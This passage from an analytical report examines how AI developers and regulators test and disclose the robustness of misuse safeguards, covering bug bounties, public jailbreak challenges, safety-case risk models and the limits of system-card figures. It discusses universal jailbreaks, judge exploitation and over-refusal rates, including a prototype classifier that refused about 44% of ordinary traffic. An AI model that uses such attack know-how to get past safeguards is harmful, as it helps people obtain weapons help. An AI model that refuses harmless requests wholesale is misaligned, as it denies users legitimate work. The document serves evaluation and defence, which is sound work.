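All of this is a strong argument against a checklist that sets one standard test and treats the results as comparable, but a much weaker one against disclosure. The 2019 checklist let authors choose their own threat model but required them to state it, and language model researchers can do the same without agreeing on a single definition of harm. If one team counts any cooperative reply as a success and another counts only useful instructions, readers who know this won't compare the two figures. Disclosure would also expose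 the defense that Rando and colleagues imagine, because readers could see that the judge and the filter were the same program. Rando and colleagues themselves want authors to disclose whether they are studying a real security risk or trying to advance scientific understanding, so that reviewers can apply the right standard.

The objection does show that a short list of conditions may not be enough. Hong and colleagues had the HarmBench classifier judge the same saved replies twice. With the original harmful request as the attacker's aim, the classifier counted 3% to 18% of replies as successes, depending on which model had helped write the attack. With the attacker's rewritten prompt instead, it counted 83% to 94%. A paper could truthfully name the HarmBench classifier as its judge in either case.

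Researchers discover such details one at a time, and each could belong on a checklist. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues called their list a living document and predicted that the most common mistakes would change. A conference that adopted disclosure rules for language models would have to keep revising those rules.

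## The UK guidance on testing safeguards, and what the law requires

Conference rules apply only to people who submit papers, but companies test their safeguards in private and use the results to decide whether to release a model. Governments have therefore started to publish advice on how to run these tests and to pass laws about what companies must disclose. The most detailed advice comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023 that had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems by the end of 2025. In February 2025 it published two voluntary documents for developers, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* and a template of questions to answer as they assess their safeguards.

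### The five steps

The AI Security Institute summarized the five steps in a post announcing its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. A developer starts by stating what its safeguards have to achieve. If its policy says that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model, the requirement is that "safeguards must prevent users from being able to" do so. Unlike the policy, the requirement is a claim about the developer's own system that a test can show to be false. The institute also suggests naming the attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions about them, much like the threat model in the 2019 checklist for image classifiers.

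In the second step, the developer lists its safeguards. The institute divides them into three kinds. System safeguards stop someone who has access from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep dangerous people out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. The developer doesn't have to share commercially sensitive details with everyone involved.

The third step is to collect evidence, which can come from red-teaming, running the safeguards on existing sets of prompts, or automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather or assess this evidence. Because new jailbreaks appear after release, the fourth step is to plan regular retesting. In the last step, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan justify its claim. The institute encourages developers to show this justification to outside reviewers and to publish a version of it, redacted if necessary.

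As summarized in the post, the steps cover some of the five test conditions. A developer that states its assumptions about attackers should say what those attackers know about the defense. The post also distinguishes red-teaming, automated attacks and fixed sets of prompts, so a developer that describes its evidence will probably reveal whether people or programs carried out the attacks. The post doesn't mention the query budget, the number of turns or the grading method. The full paper has best practices for each type of evidence, but a developer could follow them all and still redact the results.

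The first step also creates a difficulty, because a requirement that safeguards "must prevent" something fails as soon as one jailbreak works. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so none of those systems would meet such a requirement if it were read literally. A developer needs a way to express how hard a safeguard is to beat and to specify what level of difficulty is sufficient.

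### From hours of attack to an estimate of risk

Three months later, institute staff and researchers from Redwood Research, MATS and MIT published *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper presents one for an imaginary developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

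The developer's experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get the model to answer them. The red-teamers can word the requests however they like, take them in any order, and combine parts of replies from any number of interactions. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards. This produces a curve for each red-teamer showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given amount of time.

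Account bans would interrupt this test, so the developer measures their effect separately. Red-teamers keep their accounts during the main test but learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds time to their score. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts. This is a practical way to allow for bans, which otherwise make it hard to say how many attempts an attacker gets.

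Much of the design is meant to make the red team at least as capable as the novice. Contractors receive a bonus for doing well, own no shares in the company and lose their place if they do much worse than the others. Participants in a public bounty program earn money only for fulfilled requests. Red-teamers can use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks for sale on black markets, and they know at least as much about the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues took many of these recommendations from the institute's principles.

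The rules for submitting answers also affect the measured time. In the most realistic version, red-teamers don't know the correct answer and receive a heavy penalty for each wrong submission, since a real attacker would lose time by following bad instructions. The example safety case has no penalty but limits submissions to one every five minutes. In the most cautious version, red-teamers know the correct answer, so they can tell immediately when the model is wrong. A safeguard would probably seem harder to beat under the realistic rules than under the cautious ones, so a figure in hours means little unless the developer reports which rules applied.

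To turn hours into risk, Clymer and colleagues estimate the expected damage per year as

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates *R* twice, once for a world without the AI model and once for a world with the protected model. The difference is the risk the model adds. (The paper prints the formula for the world without the model with the wrong success curve in it.)

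Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. Suppose a novice could make *Q* useful requests a day to an unprotected model, and getting *r* requests past the safeguards takes extra time *E*(*r*). Then

*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*).

The novice gets just as far as with an unprotected model but takes longer, and some people will give up before then.

The numbers in this example are invented. There are ten attempts a year, each lasting 90 days, and a success causes $100 million of damage. A novice without the model succeeds 1% of the time. With an unprotected model, the chance of success is 3% after 30 days, 5% after 45 and 12% after 90. The novice makes one useful request a day with the unprotected model, but the red team finds that getting each request past the safeguards takes two extra days. Each request therefore takes three days instead of one, so the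 novice gets as far in 90 days with the protected model as in 30 days with the unprotected one.

| Situation | Equivalent days with an unprotected model | Chance of success | Expected damage per year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | None | 1% | $10 million | None |
| Model without safeguards | 90 | 12% | $120 million | $110 million |
| Safeguards cost two days per request | 30 | 3% | $30 million | $20 million |
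| New jailbreak cuts this to one day | 45 | 5% | $50 million | $40 million |

If the developer has decided that the model may add at most $25 million a year, it can release the model with these safeguards. When the red team finds the new jailbreak, the estimate rises above that limit, and the developer has to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

Red-teaming therefore has to continue after release. The imaginary developer promises to respond within a month of learning that risk is heading over the threshold. To test whether that is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing and making the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans. They describe the one-month period as arbitrary, and say it would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone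 cause serious harm within days. They also assume that a published jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try, which seems optimistic.

The weakest part of the method is its reliance on expert estimates for everything that red-teaming doesn't measure, including the number of attempts, the damage, a novice's chances without AI and how long people persist. In the example above, assuming 20 attempts a year instead of ten would raise the added risk to $40 million, just as the new jailbreak did. A company that wanted to release a model could get the result it wanted by choosing a slightly lower number of attempts, and red-teaming couldn't show that the number was wrong. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They recommend cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution would lead to false alarms. They also say the approach is hard to justify for harms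 that take only a few requests.

Still, a developer could publish the curves without the risk model. "The median red-teamer needed 40 hours to fulfill half of the requests" is a much more informative claim than "we blocked 99% of attacks." Readers who distrust the company's estimates of damage could use their own instead.

### Who has used the guidance

No developer seems to have published a completed template. The example safety case follows the five steps, but the developer in it is imaginary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, similarly proposes justifying releases with safety cases, which would show either that a model lacks dangerous abilities or that safeguards control the risk from them. This shows that the idea of a safety case has spread, but not that companies use the institute's template.

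The institute has probably had its most direct influence through its own testing. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of working with the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither account mentions the principles or the template.

Researchers at GovAI, a think tank, write in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. They recommend that all companies report in the same way how easily attackers can bypass their safeguards and how well the model performs once they do. They also recommend a separate report for each major way of offering the model, because safeguards may differ between customers. The institute's principles ask for a description of the safeguards in the deployed system, but separate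 reports would reveal whether a company had tested its strictest version while also selling a looser one.

The AI Security Institute said in 2025 that it expected to update its guidance, but as of late November 2026 its list of red-teaming publications did not include a revised version. In July 2026, an international network of such institutes, including those of the UK and the US, completed its first document on best practice for AI evaluations (AI Security Institute, 2026).

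### What the institute discloses about its own tests

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two unnamed models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to the older model, which then complied with 98% of requests. Developing a new jailbreak for the newer model took more than seven hours, and it worked on 89% of requests. The institute concluded that the required effort had risen about 40-fold.

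That is good evidence that some safeguards improved, but the figure of 40 comes from one test of each model. The safeguards chapter doesn't say how many experts or requests there were, what the experts knew about the safeguards, or who graded the replies. It does warn that the compliance rate doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them, and that a novice would probably need far longer to develop such an attack.

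The time needed also depends heavily on the subject and the model. On one model, a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes for requests outside biology and five hours for biological ones. A model with downloadable weights took 20 minutes, while a well-defended closed one took five hours. A company that advertises its biology result is therefore reporting on its best-defended subject, and the same model may be 30 times faster to break on other subjects.

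The institute says it wanted to show trends, not compare companies. It does name models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview in its *Updates on AISI's work*, when it publishes tests of hacking ability. Companies give it access to their safeguards voluntarily, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. A company might be less willing to share unreleased defenses with testers who publish its failures. A few results come out in other ways. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Readers would need to know whether that means elapsed time or one expert's working time to compare it with the seven hours in the earlier test.

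The companies disclosed more about the test conditions and less about the results. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) that it gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, internal policies on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off account bans. The testers used manual and automated attacks and produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Anthropic describes similar access in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and adds that testers could see the scores its classifiers gave their messages. OpenAI reports that an attack CAISI built against ChatGPT Agent succeeded about half the time, but neither account gives a success rate for the UK institute's attacks or the number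 of hours it spent.

| Test condition | Example safety case | Institute's two-model comparison | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the defense | At least as much as a novice would have | Not given | Extensive inside knowledge |
| Query budget | Time, with time added for bans | 10 minutes and over seven hours | Not given; bans switched off |
| Turns allowed | No limit | Not given | Not given |
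| People or programs | People, with any tools a novice could use | People | Both |
| Grading method | 0 to 1, compared with the unprotected model | Share of requests answered; judge not given | Not given |

OpenAI argues that the remaining attacks would be hard to carry out. By the end of the testing, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to develop a universal jailbreak and triggered many warnings along the way, so OpenAI expects that its monitoring would eventually get a real attacker banned. This is plausible, but the testing did not check it, because bans were switched off for the testers. OpenAI could support the claim by publishing the number of warnings per successful attack and the number at which it usually bans an account. It could also run the separate test of bans that Clymer and colleagues describe.

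### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers them a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models fall under the systemic risk rules.

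CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called this chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Companies that sign it write a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce risks, and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming it. Before putting a model on the market, they carry out a full risk assessment and report to the AI Office on the measures they have taken. EU confidentiality rules protect what they send. Signatories have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive details.

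The code's rules for frameworks call for a high-level description and do not mention any of the five test conditions. They cover topics including risk levels, the safeguards planned for each level, and the points during development when a company will run extra tests. The code sets standards for full evaluations in a separate appendix, but exempts the lighter tests that companies run along the way, such as automated ones. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate a model, unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

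The code requires signatories to reassess their framework if they have reason to believe it is no longer adequate, for example because a safeguard has become "materially less effective." A new universal jailbreak would seem to trigger this requirement. But the provision includes no measure of effectiveness, so a company that has never measured how long its safeguards withstand attack would find it hard to tell whether they have become worse.

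Companies can reasonably keep the design of a safeguard secret, since attackers could use the details, but this reason hardly applies to the test conditions. Knowing that ten red-teamers spent 200 hours, could send as many messages as they liked and had a biologist grade the answers would not help anyone get past the safeguard. Companies could publish the test conditions and share the other details only with the AI Office.

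### American state laws and federal guidance

California, New York and Illinois also rely on companies' safety frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, point out that new laws increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold companies to account. A law that requires a company to publish and follow its own framework lets the company decide how specific its promises are.

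California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework and, when they release a new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law does not require the summaries to give the number of attempts or the judge's error rate.

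New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A company could meet both requirements without disclosing how it tested its safeguards. The 72-hour deadline matters more for jailbreaks that attackers have already used to cause harm.

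Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and goes further. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could compare a company's claims about its safeguards with its test records, which readers of a published summary can't do. Whether the audits improve reporting will depend on whether auditors ask about test conditions and whether the public sees the answers.

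METR has also published a sample framework for companies that need to comply with such rules, based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53. METR (2025) warns that it doesn't consider the sample state of the art or think it reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could adopt a document like this to meet its legal obligations, even though METR would not regard the result as safe.

The main US federal text is the second public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2025. It has appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. TrustThink's summary, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), describes the draft's recommendations as voluntary and lists disclosure as the last of seven objectives. Companies that follow the draft would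 disclose more, but nobody can penalize a company for not following it.

CAISI, part of NIST, also tests safeguards directly under voluntary agreements. NIST says CAISI and the UK institute are working on best practices for measuring AI models. The two bodies see far more of companies' safeguards than the public does, and their findings can matter a great deal, as the US government's review of Claude Fable 5 showed in 2026.

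## What developers publish about their own safeguards

CAISI and the UK institute test prototypes with bans switched off and classifier scores visible, but everyone else has to judge a safeguard mostly by what its developer publishes. One of the fullest public records concerns Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A model uses it to write many example requests and replies, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. In the first version, one classifier screened the user's messages, and another read Claude's reply as it was written and could cut it off partway.

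### Two months of attacks on a prototype

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, recruited attackers through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (programs that pay outsiders to find flaws). They invited 405 of 800 applicants and counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants received ten prohibited questions and a description of the system's architecture, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. They could use any technique, and some built up to a harmful request over several turns.

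A language model judged each answer against a list of key details for that question, drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the average score of the model without safeguards.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as the unprotected model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000.

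The abstract of Sharma and colleagues' paper gives "over 3,000 estimated hours" of red-teaming, which is near the low end of their estimate. The average was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calculated the estimate from usage logs and calibrated it against participants' self-reported hours, so they warn that it may still be too high.

The finding that nobody discovered a universal jailbreak depends on a strict definition. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the vast majority of requests in a domain, but their headline result is that no report answered all ten questions, and a report that answered nine would not have changed it. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) was disappointed by this goal, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Unlike most developers,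 Sharma and colleagues published enough detail for readers to apply a lower threshold, by listing how many questions each report answered.

Sharma and colleagues also left out one report that had seemed to succeed completely. A flaw in Anthropic's setup let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged a reply. Leaving the report out makes sense for judging the classifiers, but a real attacker would not care which part of the system had failed, and someone reading "no universal jailbreak" would probably assume that the whole system had held. Sharma and colleagues disclose the flaw in a footnote and conclude that red-teamers should test the surrounding software too.

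The judge's mistakes probably made the safeguards look weaker than they were. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the judge, for example with very long answers that gained points because of their length. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

The experiment showed that classifiers could withstand a lot of skilled effort to break them, but its biggest limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. An attack success rate means little without the rate at which the safeguard blocks harmless requests, because a system that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

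Sharma and colleagues also tried to connect the result to real harm. They imagine a weapons project with many steps and assume, based on their most successful red-teamer, that an attacker gets detailed answers to 60% of questions and partial information on the rest. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a ten-step project is about 0.6%. They present this as an illustration, and the independence assumption may make the safeguards look better than they are. An attacker who is missing two answers can look for them in a textbook, ask another model or keep trying.

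### The automated test

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less compute and refused far fewer harmless requests, and trained it to block help with chemical weapons. They tested it with prepared jailbreak prompts instead of human testers. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

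The two figures come from the same prompts and the same judge, which makes the comparison much more useful than the 4.4% alone. But the attack was static, meaning that nobody adjusted the prompts after seeing the system's replies, although they included new jailbreaks and some designed to get past classifiers. Sharma and colleagues also set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many prompts in their jailbreak dataset as possible, within limits on false alarms. The judging was stricter on the safeguard than in the bounty, because an answer counted as a successful attack if it covered only a quarter of the unprotected model's topics and at least two harmful ones.

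The number of prompts is unclear because Anthropic's two accounts of the result don't obviously match. Its web page about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives 10,000, while the paper reports the result for 5,681 held-out jailbreaks, meaning ones unlike those in the training data. The statistical uncertainty is small with either number, but this is the sort of detail Kaur found missing from developers' documents.

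Sharma and colleagues' results show how much the choice of prompts matters. They took a random 10% of the prompts that people had sent during the bounty and ran them against several versions of the system. Of these prompts, 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, 14% against Claude with its usual safety training, and 0.5% with both of the prototype's classifiers switched on. About 84% of the attacks would therefore have failed with no safeguards, because the red-teamers had reworded many questions so heavily to get past the classifiers that the answers no longer contained anything prohibited. A developer who reported only that 99.5% of real attacks were blocked would be crediting the classifiers with stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. Kaur recommends running every test on an unprotected model as a control, which would reveal this problem, and Sharma and colleagues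 did run one.

### The public challenge

Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public from February 3 to February 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with it and spent roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four (a team of two) had used a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

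Depending on the unit, the same week can look like a triumph or a defeat:

- One universal jailbreak in over 300,000 interactions is a rate below 0.0004%.
- Four of the 339 participants, or 1.2%, got answers to every question.
- The safeguard as a whole lasted less than a week.

The third description is the most relevant if one person can post a universal jailbreak online for everyone else to use. The first mostly measures how many messages people sent.

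The challenge result is compatible with the paper's. By the rule for clean results, finding no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours is consistent with a true rate as high as about one per 1,600 hours, and the challenge produced one in 3,700. This calculation is rough because hours of red-teaming aren't independent trials, and the questions and classifiers had changed. Still, the bounty showed only that a few thousand hours might not be enough to find a universal jailbreak.

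Anthropic gives two reasons why the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automated judge told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone following dangerous instructions would have to try them out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix the weaknesses they found. Both points are fair, but real attackers aren't limited to seven days, and Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day.

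Anthropic also checked its judge afterward, which few developers report doing. The judge had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, including 10% of those for the fourth question. Rerunning it would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Anthropic fixed the errors and regraded the work of the two participants who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, because they were the most likely to have missed a win through a grading error.

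### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four systems, the last designed for everyday use. In that system, a detector that needs very little computing power monitors Claude's internal activity during every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which checks the request and reply together. The system uses about 3.5% as much computing power as Anthropic's implementation of the older design.

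Human red-teamers tried to get each of the four systems to answer eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues count a jailbreak as "high-risk" if it gets answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. They divide the number of high-risk jailbreaks by the number of messages the red-teamers sent, because some systems were tested much more than others.

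| System | Messages from red-teamers | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 1,000 messages | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and reply | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 | 0.050% |

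The rate of high-risk jailbreaks falls from the older systems to the newer ones, but the production system's rate is based on a single discovery. The 95% confidence interval for one event in 198,000 messages extends to 0.028 per thousand, above the older design's rate. Pooling the three newer systems gives eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 messages, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large in the newer systems' favor would appear about one time in 20. This is reasonable evidence that the newer designs are harder to break, but there is almost no evidence that the production system is better than the two before it.

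Before testing the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave the red-teamers sample questions with scoring lists. The systems protected different Claude models too. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, so they don't explain away the improvement, but they make the rates less comparable than such precise figures suggest.

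Dividing by the number of messages also has a weakness, because a red-teamer who uses a script to send thousands of nearly identical messages lowers the discovery rate without making the safeguard any stronger. The production system received about 198,000 messages in an estimated 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds. Cunningham and colleagues drop users whom the classifiers rarely refused, to exclude people who were using the program for something else, but that would not remove the scripted messages. One high-risk jailbreak in 1,736 hours is therefore more useful to report than one in 198,000 messages, though it is less impressive.

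A rate per message also doesn't show what a large number of attackers could do. If the discovery rates stayed constant, 10,000 messages would give a 17% chance of finding at least one high-risk jailbreak in the older design and a 5% chance in the production system. With 100,000 messages, the chances would be 85% and 40%, and with a million, both would be at least 99%. A popular model's users could send a million messages very quickly, although most of them aren't trying to break it.

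Cunningham and colleagues emphasize in their abstract that no attack on the production system got detailed answers to all eight questions. But the one high-risk jailbreak got answers to at least six, or 75%, which is enough to count as universal on FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*. It also meets their own definition of a universal jailbreak, given in a footnote, as a strategy that works on a majority of the target questions.

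Anthropic stresses in the main text that no jailbreak from the bounty answered every question on the third system, which runs two classifiers in sequence. It adds in another footnote that expert red-teamers outside the program found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in the table therefore applies only to the bounty participants. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the footnote, but the number of hours those experts needed would have been more informative than anything in the table.

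Cunningham and colleagues write that the production system's refusal rate of 0.05% is much lower than the 0.38% Sharma and colleagues reported. But their own implementation of the older design refused 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement is modest. The two systems in between refused even less.

Anthropic's three tests with human attackers disclose the conditions as follows:

| Test condition | Bounty on the prototype | Public challenge | Bounty on the production system |
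|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the defense | Attackers knew the architecture | Method already published | Largely the same protocol as the first bounty |
| Query budget | About 4,720 hours over two months | Over 300,000 interactions, about 3,700 hours, one week | About 198,000 messages, 1,736 hours |
| Turns allowed | Several | No limit mentioned | No limit mentioned |
| People or programs | People, some helped by other models | People | People |
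| Grading method | Model with a list of details; half the unprotected model's score | Claude, comparing answers with an unprotected model's | Same as the first bounty |

This is far more than most of the figures in earlier sections came with. The weakest entries are for turns, probably because nobody restricted the number of turns. The main omission is the judge's error rates. Anthropic gives some for the public challenge, but they cover only how often the judge refused to grade, not how often it graded wrongly.

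### Figures in the newest system cards

System cards cover everything from biology to hallucinations, and their claims about safeguards are shorter than those in a research paper, which can spend pages on one safeguard. In the card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic promised results from internal and external red-teaming of the model's cyber safeguards and concluded that breaking them was "extremely difficult" but not impossible, as quoted by SC Media. CyberScoop noted that Anthropic reported no universal jailbreaks in its launch announcement but did not say whether testers had found partial ones. Willison had made the same complaint 16 months earlier. The omission soon mattered, because the jailbreak that led the US government to intervene days after the launch was reportedly a narrow one.

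By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting jailbreak findings by severity. Its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, the top level of a severity scale. This is better than a simple yes or no on universality, provided readers know where the critical level begins. The card also reports single-turn and multi-turn tests separately. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to harmful single-turn requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. With only one of these results, readers would have concluded either that the new model was worse or that nothing had changed.

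It also matters which product a robustness figure describes. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, share an underlying model, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while approved organizations can apply to use Mythos. A figure for one therefore can't be applied to the other.

Any robustness claim should appear alongside how often the safeguards catch harmless requests, since conservative settings catch more of them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Fable 5 were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes caught harmless requests. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% for the production classifiers, because a session can contain many messages and Fable 5's safeguards cover cybersecurity,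 where harmless and harmful requests look much more alike.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also separates some of the conditions, with different sections for static and multi-turn jailbreak tests. Elsewhere, the company reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, a large improvement over the 59% refused by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The figure counts only refusals, though. A reply that isn't a refusal might still be useless to an attacker, or a separate classifier might block it before the user sees it. If 8.5% is the rate for a single try, the share of requests that would get through within ten independent tries could be anywhere from 8.5%, if the same requests get through every time, to 59%, if every request has the same chance on each try. For GPT-5.6 Sol the range is 41% to over 99%. OpenAI could show where in these ranges the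 models fall by publishing results at one, ten and a hundred attempts, which would take only computing time.

OpenAI claims more generally that Astra is "significantly more robust" than its predecessor. It bases this on offline tests, internal and external jailbreak testing, and two automated methods. It replays jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that they no longer work, and it attacks the model with its latest automated red-teaming programs. Replaying old jailbreaks is useful for catching problems that return, but it tests only a fixed set of attacks that OpenAI already knew about and could train against. The new automated attacks are better evidence, and a reader would want to know how often they succeeded and on what budget.

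An outside test of a later model shows why reports should also state which configuration was tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant with the biological classifiers switched off, which rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all such requests. Every variant with full production safeguards had refused them throughout, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed the weakness.

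### Reasons for withholding details

Developers leave out details mainly because attackers read system cards too. Sharma and colleagues say that, "to preserve system security," they omit certain details of how they trained their classifiers. Developers also want to protect commercial secrets, and California's SB 53 explicitly allows them to redact trade secrets. Companies can argue, too, that defenses change so often that published figures soon go out of date. Anthropic's comments on its public challenge give this argument some support, since the company would normally respond to a new jailbreak by updating its classifiers.

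Developers have good reasons to withhold the prompts that worked, the classifiers' training data and the exact scores at which they block a reply. But Anthropic's papers show that a company can publish its test conditions safely. Anthropic disclosed the number of participants, their hours, their messages, the scoring threshold and the general design of the system, none of which would let a reader reproduce an attack. Developers can account for changing defenses by dating each figure and naming the version tested. Cunningham and colleagues did this for four systems in one paper, which is more informative than reporting on any one of them alone.

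Some conditions are riskier to publish than others. If a company disclosed how many blocked messages lead to a ban, attackers could stop just short of that number. A breakdown by subject could show them which subject to try first, and the list of details that a judge looks for in a biology answer may itself be dangerous. Developers can usually publish a safer version. For example, Sharma and colleagues write that only four reports answered the hardest of their ten questions, while more than 30 answered the easiest, which shows how uneven the protection was. A company can give this range without revealing which questions were hardest or easiest.

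Companies also have reasons to stay silent that they are less likely to mention. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that developers like to boast about withstanding outside red-teaming, so admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts them. They also cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits could discourage developers from documenting risks, because the records might help someone prove negligence. These incentives suggest that companies will voluntarily disclose the least when their results are worst, though they don't show that any particular company has hidden anything.

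### Bug bounties that bind the researchers

People who have attacked a developer's system are best placed to check the developer's figures, but many of them have signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training program MATS, and Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, quote the terms. Participants in Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks may not tell anyone outside the program about a jailbreak "without express consent," even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's terms are similar: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." It's unclear whether a participant whose jailbreak also works on another company's model may warn that company.

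The arrangements differ widely among developers:

| Developer | How outsiders can report a jailbreak | Secrecy terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | Bounty, by application | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber | Open program, unpaid | None; researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing |
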